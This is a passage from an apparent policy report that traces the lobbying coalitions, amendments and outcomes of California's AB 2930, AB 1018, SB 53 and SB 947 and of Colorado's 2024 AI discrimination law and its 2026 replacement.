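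EFF's opposition to AB 2930 also weakens the diversion claim in its letter on SB 1047. Three weeks after sending that letter, EFF was on record opposing the year's main California bill on present harms. EFF could consistently believe that present harms deserved more attention and that AB 2930 was a poor way to address them, but its reason for opposing the bill had nothing to do with frontier bills.

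The ACLU's reasons are harder to establish because the Senate committee's analysis lists ACLU California Action as an opponent but does not quote it or summarize its argument. The group was not on the April list, so it registered its opposition later, while Bauer-Kahan was amending the bill. Some of the amendments, such as the one that kept impact assessments secret from the public, could have worried a civil-liberties group. But it is only a guess from the timing that they prompted the ACLU's opposition, and the group may have objected to the bill from the start and sent its letter late. Nothing in the analysis shows that it agreed with the banks or with Google.

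Civil-liberties and digital-rights groups were divided. The Center for Democracy and Technology moved from conditional to full support for the same text that EFF and the ACLU opposed.

### How AB 2930 ended

The Assembly passed AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14. In the Senate, legislators narrowed it to cover only employment. The session ended on August 31, 2024, without a Senate floor vote.

SB 1047, the frontier bill, had cleared its final vote two days earlier and may have hurt AB 2930's chances in 2024, but similar bills had failed before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The Assembly privacy committee held AB 2269, a bill on discrimination by automated systems, in 2020, and AB 331 failed in 2023. This history makes it less likely that AB 2930 failed because passing SB 1047 had left legislators unwilling to regulate AI further.

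### AB 1018: a stronger bill and a larger coalition

Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill, AB 1018, restored much of what the civil-rights coalition had given up. It required outside audits and added a right to appeal and a broader right to opt out. SEIU California, which had dropped off the AB 2930 register, sponsored AB 1018 with TechEquity.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 analysis of AB 1018 lists 57 organizations in support and 66 in opposition. The supporters include labor unions, fair-housing and immigrant-rights groups, Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The list does not include the ACLU and EFF, which had opposed AB 2930, or the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had supported it.

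Public bodies opposed AB 1018 as well. The University of California was on the July 2025 list, and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, and Los Angeles County had joined it by August 2026. AB 1018 covered public agencies that used decision software, and they expected it to be expensive. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduced their estimates:

- The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year after that.
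- The courts put their costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They feared losing the software that judges use to assess defendants before trial, because its developers might not bother to comply.
- The State Water Board worried that the bill could cover Excel workbooks.

These estimates came from agencies with an interest in avoiding the work, and some relied on very broad interpretations of the bill. The August 2026 version explicitly excludes spreadsheets. Still, the estimates gave legislators a reason to hesitate that had little to do with Silicon Valley or SB 1047.

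### What the amendments removed

At the Senate Judiciary hearing on July 15, 2025, Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the right to opt out, drop the audits for businesses that used decision software, and delay the audits for developers until 2030. Staff regretted losing the audits for businesses, noting "the benefits of having this layer of oversight." The committee approved the bill 11 to 2.

The Senate's amendments of September 5 excluded some generative AI. In the August 2026 text, the exclusion applies to a system that nobody intends or advertises for profiling people to make important decisions about them. The bill would still cover software sold for screening tenants, but probably not a general-purpose chatbot, even if a landlord used it for the same job. This gap is sizable because general-purpose models can do much of what specialized screening software does.

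The largest cuts came in August 2026. Amendments on August 21 removed the impact assessments and the remaining audits. A week later, further amendments exempted state agencies and made the attorney general the only enforcer.

| | AB 2930, July 2024 | AB 1018, early July 2025 | AB 1018, August 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for discrimination | Developers and some users, yearly | Developers, yearly | None |
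| Outside audit | None | Developers, and users whose systems affect more than 6,000 people in three years | None |
| Notice before the decision | To each person | To each person | A general notice on a website is enough |
| Opt-out | Only if software alone decides and an alternative is feasible | Yes, with exceptions | None |
| Explanation afterward | Yes | Yes, within five days | After an adverse decision, within 30 days, with details on request |
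| Correction of data | Yes | Yes | After an adverse decision, if the user has more than 25 employees |
| Appeal | No | Yes | After an adverse decision, if the user has more than 25 employees |
| Who enforces | Privacy agency, Civil Rights Department, attorney general, local prosecutors | Attorney general, local prosecutors, Civil Rights Department, Labor Commissioner | Attorney general |

Under the last version, the woman with the mistaken eviction on her record could have appealed, and the landlord would have had to reverse a decision that it found to be incorrect. But nobody would have had to check the software for bias before the landlord used it on her. While an individual appeal can expose a mistaken eviction record, it is a poor way to find out that a model gives lower scores to Black applicants in general, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

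In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce's coalition wanted to delete the opt-out, notices and appeals, arguing that a bill requiring companies to assess their own systems did not need them. It got rid of the opt-out and the outside audits, and won its request for a single enforcer. But the notices and appeals stayed in the bill in a weaker form, and the bill no longer required the assessments that the coalition had been willing to discuss.

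These concessions did not end the opposition. Between August 22 and August 30, 2026, the California Bankers Association, California Life Sciences and the payments company Fiserv left the list of opponents. Contra Costa and Ventura counties and the California Department of Insurance joined it. The Chamber of Progress, a tech trade group, called the changes "a small step in the right direction" but still objected to the cost of notices, corrections and appeals.

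The list of supporters barely changed between July 2025 and August 30, 2026, with the same 57 organizations appearing on both dates, even though the bill had lost its testing requirement in between. The organizations may have decided that notice and appeal rights were still worth having. But staff may also have carried the old list forward, since the supporting argument printed on August 30 still included the claim that AB 1018 would ensure testing for discrimination.

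The notable change in that list was SEIU California's move from sponsor on August 22 to ordinary supporter by August 30, which left TechEquity as the only sponsor. The amendments made between those dates took enforcement powers away from the Labor Commissioner, which a union had reason to dislike. Staff did not say why SEIU's role had changed.

### Wiener and the inactive file

AB 1018 was ready for a Senate vote when it went to the inactive file on September 13, 2025. The official entry reads "Ordered to inactive file at the request of Senator Wiener." Out of context, it looks as though Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, shelved the main civil-rights bill on AI.

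The evidence instead suggests a routine motion. Bauer-Kahan had announced the day before that she was pausing the bill until 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* attributes the delay to further talks with interested groups and "productive conversations with the Governor's office." It includes supportive statements from TechEquity and a board member of an SEIU local, so the sponsors accepted the pause, at least in public.

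An Assembly member cannot make motions on the Senate floor, so a senator has to handle an Assembly bill there. The entry most likely records Wiener doing that for Bauer-Kahan. He had voted for AB 1018 in the Judiciary Committee two months earlier, and she had voted for SB 1047 in 2024. The two legislators supported each other's bills more openly than most of the advocates did.

The mention of the governor's office matters more than the mention of Wiener, because a likely veto can stop a bill that has the votes to pass. Bauer-Kahan evidently thought she needed to negotiate with Newsom's staff before going further. The announcement gives no details of what they wanted.

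### AB 1018's last days

The Senate took AB 1018 off the inactive file on August 21, 2026, amended it twice, and had it ready for a final vote on August 30, one day before the deadline for passing bills. As of December 1, CalMatters' legislative database showed no later action and labeled the bill "in progress."

The Legislature has adjourned its two-year session, as Alajaji (2026) noted for EFF in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives September 30 as the governor's deadline for signing bills. A bill dies if it has not passed both houses by the end of the session, and AB 1018 also needed the Assembly to approve the Senate's changes. It therefore almost certainly died without a Senate floor vote, as AB 2930 had. Bauer-Kahan or a successor would have to introduce a new bill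 in 2027.

It is hard to assign responsibility without a vote. No senator had to go on record against either bill, and no roll call shows how many votes each was short.

### The workplace bills

Labor's narrower bills eventually did better. SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to give workers at least 30 days' notice before using automated decision systems. It would also have let workers correct their data and appeal decisions, and banned some uses of the technology. It passed the Legislature in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it that October.

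A second attempt, SB 947, became law in September 2026. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one primarily, a human must corroborate its output, and the employer must notify the worker and, if asked, describe the data used. The law also forbids employers to use such systems to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it. Tobey and colleagues write that no other state bans relying solely on software for these decisions.

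SB 947 covers only a small part of what AB 1018 was meant to regulate. It protects people who already have a job from automated discipline and dismissal, so these rules would not apply to a biased résumé-screening tool like Amazon's, and the bill does not protect renters or borrowers.

SB 947's success fits EFF's view that different settings need different rules. Alajaji counted the signing as a win and credited EFF's labor partners for championing the bill. But SB 7 also had a narrow scope, and it failed a year earlier. SB 947 also had the support of organized labor, and few groups with comparable influence in Sacramento represent rejected tenants or loan applicants.

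### Where the catastrophic-risk groups were

No catastrophic-risk group is listed as supporting or opposing AB 2930 in its July 2024 register, or AB 1018 in its registers from April 2025, July 2025 and August 2026. Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute are absent from all four. This finding does not cover SB 7 and SB 947, which have separate registers.

Encode's absence is the most surprising. Algorithmic bias had been one of its first concerns as a student movement, and it knew both the Legislature and Economic Security California Action, its co-sponsor on SB 1047. Economic Security supported AB 2930 while sponsoring SB 1047, so working on one bill did not rule out a letter supporting the other.

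The safety groups did not oppose the bills on these registers. They may have stayed quiet because they lacked staff or thought discrimination was outside their expertise. Most established civil-rights groups had been just as quiet about SB 1047.

AB 1018 had plenty of supporters, so a safety group's signature would probably have made little difference. The bill's problems were its costs to public agencies, business opposition and uncertain support from the governor. The safety groups could have helped in the argument over audits. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute argued for outside audits of frontier developers, and SB 1047 passed both houses with that requirement. A year later, the Chamber of Commerce asked the same Legislature to let the makers and users of decision software assess themselves. The safety groups could have responded with the 2024 argument for outside audits, but they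 are not listed among the organizations that defended AB 1018's audits before legislators removed the audits from the bill.

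## California's SB 53, 2025

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models instead. Scott Wiener based his next frontier bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

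Nine organizations registered opposition to the final bill, far fewer than had opposed SB 1047. SB 53's supporters included safety groups, unions, parents' groups and an AI company, but not the established civil-rights organizations that were backing AB 1018 that year.

### The governor's working group

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. Wiener later told legislators that the group had included one of SB 1047's most vocal opponents, which made its findings harder for the industry to dismiss.

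The report took a "trust but verify" approach. AI developers know more about the dangers of their models than anyone else, and the experts worried that companies might hide what they knew, as tobacco companies had hidden the link between smoking and cancer. They recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and test results, report serious incidents, and let outsiders check their work, and that whistleblowers get stronger protection. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

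In April, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 supporters and no opponents, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May. Three weeks after the final report, Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, which his office described in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He told an Assembly committee that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill," according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

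### What the law requires

Most of the duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 1047 used, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The San Francisco Public Press identified five such companies when the law passed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework explaining how the company decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments.

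Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents, but their transparency reports can be much shorter.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or, without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, and it does not list discrimination.

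SB 53 does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban the release of dangerous models, so a company could comply by disclosing a serious risk and following a weak framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework.

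CalCompute survived as a plan that depends on future state funding. A 14-member consortium is to design it, with three seats for labor organizations and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest groups.

### What legislators removed

SB 53 was strongest in July, after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended it. Legislators cut it back in late August and again on September 5. The table draws on two analyses by the committee.

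| | After the July committee amendments | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
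| Risks from models used only inside the company | Company publishes its assessments | Company sends the state confidential summaries |
| Changes to which companies are covered | Attorney general can make them | Only the Legislature can, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Local regulation of frontier models | Not restricted | Barred |

The audits had come from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's committee. Its staff compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and chose 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. The day before, Bauer-Kahan had accepted the same date for audits of decision software in AB 1018. A larger auditing industry would have helped both bills, so civil-rights and safety advocates shared a practical interest in building one.

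Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce argued that nobody understood the technology better than its developers, and that a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make it safer. The Chamber's side won, and the audits were removed. This took SB 53 further from the working group's report it was based on, which had called outside assessment essential. The working group had also warned against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, because small ones such as China's DeepSeek can build risky models, but legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold fivefold.

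It is not clear who asked for each change. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the groups sponsoring the bill, told the committee in September that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other parties, according to CalMatters. Wiener's spokesman told the Public Press that tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had also taken part. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. After the governor's 2024 veto, the administration had the most leverage in those talks.

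### The register of September 2025

The Assembly privacy committee heard the amended bill on September 11. Its register contains 56 entries in support but only 54 organizations, because Encode appears under three names. Many are AI safety groups, research outfits and small tech companies that had also supported SB 1047. The others include:

- **Labor:** SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions and a council of iron workers' unions.
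- **Child safety and youth:** Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Design It For Us.
- **Privacy and tech accountability:** Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action, Tech Oversight California, the Center for Digital Democracy and The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers.
- **AI developers:** Anthropic, the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

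Among these groups, SEIU California, TechEquity and the iron workers had already supported SB 1047. Oakland Privacy had said it would support that bill only if it was changed, but it backed SB 53 from April. The main new supporters were the labor federation and a large bloc of child-safety groups.

SB 1047 had 47 supporters in July 2024, so the total grew only modestly. Consumer Watchdog and the Latino Community Foundation supported SB 1047 but are not on the SB 53 list, even though the foundation had praised CalCompute.

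SEIU California and TechEquity had a great deal at stake in two bills that week. They sponsored AB 1018, which went to the inactive file two days after this hearing, the same day SB 53 cleared its final vote.

### The reasons supporters gave

On August 7, the labor federation, the iron workers, Common Sense Media and The Signals Network joined the sponsors in signing a letter that Encode (2025) published. They based their case for SB 53 on the working group's report and the risks of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also praised CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but did not mention jobs, working conditions or discrimination. The unions were willing to endorse an argument about catastrophic risk, but their signatures do not show whether it was their main reason for supporting the bill.

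SEIU California and TechEquity did not sign that letter. A TechEquity representative spoke for the bill in July but gave only a name, organization and position, as did other supporters who were not main witnesses.

The child-safety groups gave their reasons in much more detail. In a September 24 letter to Newsom, also published by Encode (2025), 23 organizations compared AI to social media. They wrote that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new, and that the companies behind it were now building advanced AI. They argued that whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, both formerly of Facebook, could have come forward years sooner if SB 53's protections had existed earlier.

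This was the groups' own argument, and it drew on years of work on harm to children. The rest of the letter relied heavily on the sponsors' August text. It repeated that companies would report incidents to the attorney general, although the September amendments had them report to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The letter named the correct office on its first page.

The comparison with social media is also imperfect, because a chatbot that encouraged one child to commit suicide would not meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Wiener raised such cases at the September hearing and acknowledged that they "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions. The law gave the groups no direct remedy for the harms they knew best, though they could still hope that regulating the largest risks would make AI companies more open about other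 dangers.

Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, again prioritized CalCompute. Its director, Teri Olle, focused on it in her testimony at both Assembly hearings. She said that Stanford had 300 of the specialized chips used for large AI models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. As in 2024, the Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute and opposed the rest of the bill.

### The missing civil-rights organizations

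The Greenlining Institute, Equal Rights Advocates, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area, the ACLU and EFF do not appear on either side of the register. None of them gave a reason for their absence in the committee analyses or the two coalition letters.

The first three had also been silent on SB 1047. They had little reason to take a position on SB 53, since it contained nothing on hiring, housing or lending, and AB 1018 needed their help in the same months.

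EFF's absence is more informative because it had asked for extensive changes to SB 1047. SB 53 did not require identity checks on people who rent computing power or sworn safety certificates, and it kept the public computing cluster that EFF liked. This may have been enough to keep EFF from objecting again, but EFF did not register support. EFF may also have had no staff to spare.

### How coalition partners responded to the cuts

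Every entry on the July register was still there in September, so nobody had formally withdrawn. This is limited evidence that they were satisfied, because the September amendments were less than a week old and committee staff cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. SEIU California and TechEquity had registered by July 16, when the bill protected contractors and was about to gain audits, so their names on the September list do not prove that they approved of the final version. The child-safety groups clearly did approve of it, because they wrote to Newsom after the amendments.

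Two partners later criticized the whistleblower provisions. In the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network called the narrower coverage "concerning." Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said her organization had wanted broad, standard protections but got rules for certain employees and certain catastrophic threats. The article does not report that either group withdrew its support.

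Rosenberg also argued that employees would need a crystal ball to prove that a danger would cause enough damage to qualify, but this overstates the difficulty. Under the text that committee staff summarized, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That can cover a warning about a disaster that has not happened. But Rosenberg was right that the law excludes most people who might give such a warning, including contractors who test models.

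Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a safety group, defended the narrower rule, a compromise that a privacy group and a whistleblower organization disliked. He told the Public Press that protecting too many people could lead some of them to use the law unfairly against companies, and that Encode took the developers' concerns about trade secrets seriously.

The safety groups also disagreed among themselves on some points. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute criticized the new limits on reporting stolen models. She argued that a theft should itself be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure and can lead to injuries later. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that anyone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards.

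### Why SB 53 attracted wider support

SB 53's weaker requirements explain the industry's response better than they explain the unions' support. Anthropic wrote that it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and that SB 53 would formalize what it and other developers already did. Companies that still objected mostly did so in Wiener's office instead of in public, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. But SEIU California and TechEquity had supported the stronger SB 1047, so their support did not depend on weaker requirements.

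The final votes also suggest that weakening the bill had limits as a way to win votes. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57–7, a much wider margin than SB 1047's 48–16. But the Senate vote was 29–8, almost the same as the 30–9 vote that sent SB 1047 to Newsom.

CalCompute and the whistleblower rules gave some partners their own reasons to support SB 53, most clearly Economic Security and The Signals Network, and likely the University of California, which could end up running the CalCompute cluster. The unions' support is harder to explain this way. No union was on the register in April, when the bill contained little besides these two provisions. SEIU California and the iron workers appeared by July, after Wiener had added the safety disclosures. They may have just filed late, as SEIU did on SB 1047, but the timing is not evidence that CalCompute and the whistleblower rules brought them in.

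The political climate had also changed. In early July the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, and Wiener presented his expanded bill as building on that vote. Neither coalition letter mentions it. Both rely instead on the report of the governor's working group, which gave supporters an argument Newsom could not easily reject because he had commissioned it. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as good for both innovation and public safety. The working group's report probably did more to secure his signature than to recruit unions or parents' groups.

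Coalition work best explains the child-safety bloc. Between July and September, 16 entries were added to the register, and 11 of those organizations signed the September 24 letter, which listed Design It For Us and Encode first. So many related groups are unlikely to have discovered a frontier bill separately in the same eight weeks. There is no sign of a similar effort to recruit Greenlining or Equal Rights Advocates, and the safety groups had not registered support for AB 1018, the bill those two organizations cared about most.

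## Colorado's 2024 discrimination law and its 2026 replacement

Colorado passed the kind of law that civil-rights advocates could not get through California's Senate. On May 17, 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the first broad state law against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with one that does not require anyone to test software for discrimination.

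Labor unions opposed the 2024 bill as too weak, defended the law in 2025 against attempts to weaken it, and then disagreed with some of their allies about the replacement. The catastrophic-risk groups do not appear in the main records of any of these disputes.

### What SB 24-205 required

The law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made an important decision about someone or was a substantial factor in one. Developers of these systems and the "deployers" that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the duties of each.

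A developer had to give deployers the information they needed for an impact assessment. It also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of discrimination. If it learned that a system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and known deployers.

Deployers had to run a risk-management program, complete an impact assessment, and review each system every year. They had to tell people when a system was helping to decide their case, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal against an adverse decision, with a human reviewer if that was technically feasible.

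If a company met these requirements, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care, and the state would have needed evidence to rebut that presumption. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Banks and insurers counted as compliant if they were already subject to certain other rules on their use of such systems.

### Who asked for the bill

Legislators started the bill themselves. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, developed it alongside James Maroney, a Connecticut senator with a similar bill. Both had worked with a bipartisan, multistate group of lawmakers convened the year before by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, according to the forum's own *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

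Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the session ended. The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024) reported that the only supporters at the first hearing, on April 24, were a group of students whom Rodriguez had not expected. Everyone else asked the committee to amend or kill the bill. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the ACLU, the attorney general's office and the governor's technology office were among those seeking amendments.

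Colorado's lobbying disclosures are more informative than California's registers because they show when clients changed their positions. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reproduces the disclosures, lists only one client, Consumer Reports, as "supporting." The Colorado AFL-CIO, the teachers' union AFT Colorado and Teamsters Local 455 began as opponents in April. By the last day of the session, May 8, the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters had moved to "monitoring" and AFT Colorado to "amending."

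These unions wanted a tougher bill. Kjersten Forseth, the AFL-CIO's lobbyist, told senators in April that the bill relied on companies to report on themselves, defined its terms too loosely to be enforced, and gave developers the benefit of the doubt on discrimination.

Forseth testified against the bill again on May 4, this time before a House committee. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists her on the same panel as the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company, and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. All three opposed the bill, but labor thought it required too little of companies and business groups thought it required too much.

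The House passed the bill 41–22, and the Senate gave final approval by 28–7. Polis signed it reluctantly. A month later, more than a year before the law was due to take effect, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised in an open letter to work with industry and others on changing it. Phil Weiser, the attorney general, was the only official who could enforce the law, and Rodriguez had written it.

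### What the critics wanted instead

That fall, 13 labor, consumer and civil-rights groups, including the ACLU of Colorado, the three unions, Consumer Reports, EPIC and California's TechEquity Action, proposed their own changes to the law. The public interest coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a set of slides explaining their position, praises the law's notices, appeals and impact assessments but argues for a much stricter law.

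The coalition wanted to ban discriminatory systems outright instead of requiring reasonable care. It argued that US law prohibits discrimination even when someone took care to avoid it, and that a softer standard for software made little sense when one biased system could affect millions of people. The first point is right about federal employment law, where a practice can be illegal because of its effects alone, though some other discrimination claims require intent.

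The coalition also wanted to stop companies from deciding for themselves that the law did not apply to them. It pointed to New York City's ordinance on hiring software, which covers only tools that effectively replace human judgment. An employer can avoid disclosure by saying that a manager has the final word, even if the manager approves whatever the software recommends. Job applicants cannot challenge that claim because they do not know the software exists. The coalition cited a study by academic and public-interest researchers that found companies had almost totally ignored the ordinance. It therefore warned Colorado against narrowing "substantial factor" to "controlling factor," the phrase that civil-rights advocates had just persuaded Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to drop from AB 2930 in California.

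The groups also asked for a private right of action, enforcement by local district attorneys, and tests of whether a system worked at all and whether it broke labor or consumer law. They objected to an exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees, which they said was far more generous than the exemptions in other civil-rights laws.

The slides also help explain why unions dropped their opposition in the bill's last week. The original version let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary." After public-interest groups objected, legislators limited this to trade secrets and required companies to tell people when they withheld something. The coalition called several such provisions compromises it did not much like, and warned that it would demand more if industry reopened them.

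National privacy groups took a similar view of the finished law. EPIC's *Colorado Is First State to Pass Broad AI Legislation* found "significant weaknesses," including the lack of a private right of action, but also important protections. EFF later called the law an important start, asked Colorado to strengthen it and remove the presumption of reasonable care, and urged other states to pass their own laws. Colorado's law covered many kinds of decisions, so EFF evidently did not object to every broad law, even though it had opposed AB 2930 as a one-size-fits-all bill.

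### The failed repair of May 2025

Rodriguez tried to revise the law in the next session with SB 25-318, which would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). Neither side supported the bill at its hearing on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) records opposition from the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver chamber, requests for amendments from TechNet and the bankers, and a neutral position from the AFL-CIO. Rodriguez then asked the committee to reject the bill, and it agreed 5–2.

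The most damaging testimony came from Attorney General Phil Weiser, who called the 2024 law "problematic" and recommended a one-year delay (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). He argued that AI was hard to separate from ordinary software, so the law could impose costly assessments on organizations unprepared for them. He suggested that deployers might start by simply disclosing that they used AI, and that developers should do any assessments, with an exemption for start-ups. He also warned that policing so many deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

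The coalition had worried about weak enforcement for the same reason. It wanted individuals and district attorneys to help enforce the law, while Weiser wanted less enforcement work. The law had no private right of action, so nobody else could have made up for his reluctance to enforce it.

### The special session of August 2025

On August 6, Polis called legislators back to Denver to deal with the effects of federal tax and spending changes on the state budget, and added AI to the agenda. TechEquity Action asked him to strengthen the law. Its *A Call to Strengthen Colorado’s AI Leadership in the Special Session* (2025) described the law as conservative, called for it to cover more systems, and warned that other states would learn from a retreat that corporate pressure works.

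The Colorado coalition chose a more defensive strategy and backed Rodriguez's AI Sunshine Act, SB 25B-004, which would have replaced the law with a narrower one. Forseth wrote in *Fighting against AI Discrimination and Overreach at the State Capitol* (2025) that the AFL-CIO had proposed the bill with 50 other organizations. Pluribus News' *Consumer, labor groups back plan to replace Colorado AI law* called it a "significant retrenchment."

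The ACLU of Colorado's *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination* explained that the Sunshine Act would keep people's rights to know about automated decisions and to see and correct the data behind them. Developers would have had to warn deployers if a system might violate civil-rights or consumer law, and would have been jointly responsible for violations unless they could show that the deployer had misused the system. The coalition valued this liability, offered in exchange for less paperwork, because it would give developers a reason to test for discrimination.

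A group of moderate Democrats offered a competing bill with bipartisan support. It would have let the attorney general sue developers and deployers under existing consumer-protection law while limiting lawsuits by individuals, according to Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session*. Supporters of the Sunshine Act called this bill the "Big Tech Immunity Act," which was an exaggeration because the state could still have sued. Republicans planned two more bills, one to repeal the law and one to narrow it.

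None of these plans passed. According to Forseth, the AFL-CIO reached a compromise on the Sunshine Act, but Google, Amazon, Workday and the state and US chambers of commerce then fought it. She does not say who else accepted the compromise. Legislators kept the bill's number but removed its contents. Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) shows that the version Polis signed on August 28 only postponed the 2024 law from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

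### The task force and xAI's lawsuit

Polis had also convened a private working group of people from unions, consumer groups and business associations, on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The group went through 11 drafts in six months, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players*, and unanimously backed the final draft, which it released in March 2026.

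The following month, a federal court challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department made it doubtful that the 2024 law would take effect even if the working group's plan failed. In late April, Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, and a judge ordered a 14-day pause, as The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Under the agreement, xAI would ask for a longer block within 28 days after the state finished writing rules for the 2024 law or its replacement, so a new law would not necessarily end the case.

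xAI is also subject to California's frontier law, SB 53. A frontier developer was thus suing over a law that civil-rights groups had defended, while the safety groups that concentrate on such developers had taken no recorded part in its defense.

### What the replacement kept and dropped

Rodriguez introduced the working group's plan, with few changes, as SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34–1, the House passed it 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The table, based mainly on the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), compares it with the 2024 law.

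| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | None |
| Impact assessment and risk program | Yes, for deployers | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Information from developers to deployers | Yes, including material for impact assessments | Yes, including intended uses, known limitations and instructions for human review |
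| Notice that software is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons for the decision | The software's role, within 30 days, with more information on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request |
| Chance to fix violations | A defense for companies that find and correct them and follow a recognized framework | 60 days' notice where a fix is possible, until 2030 |
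| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general |

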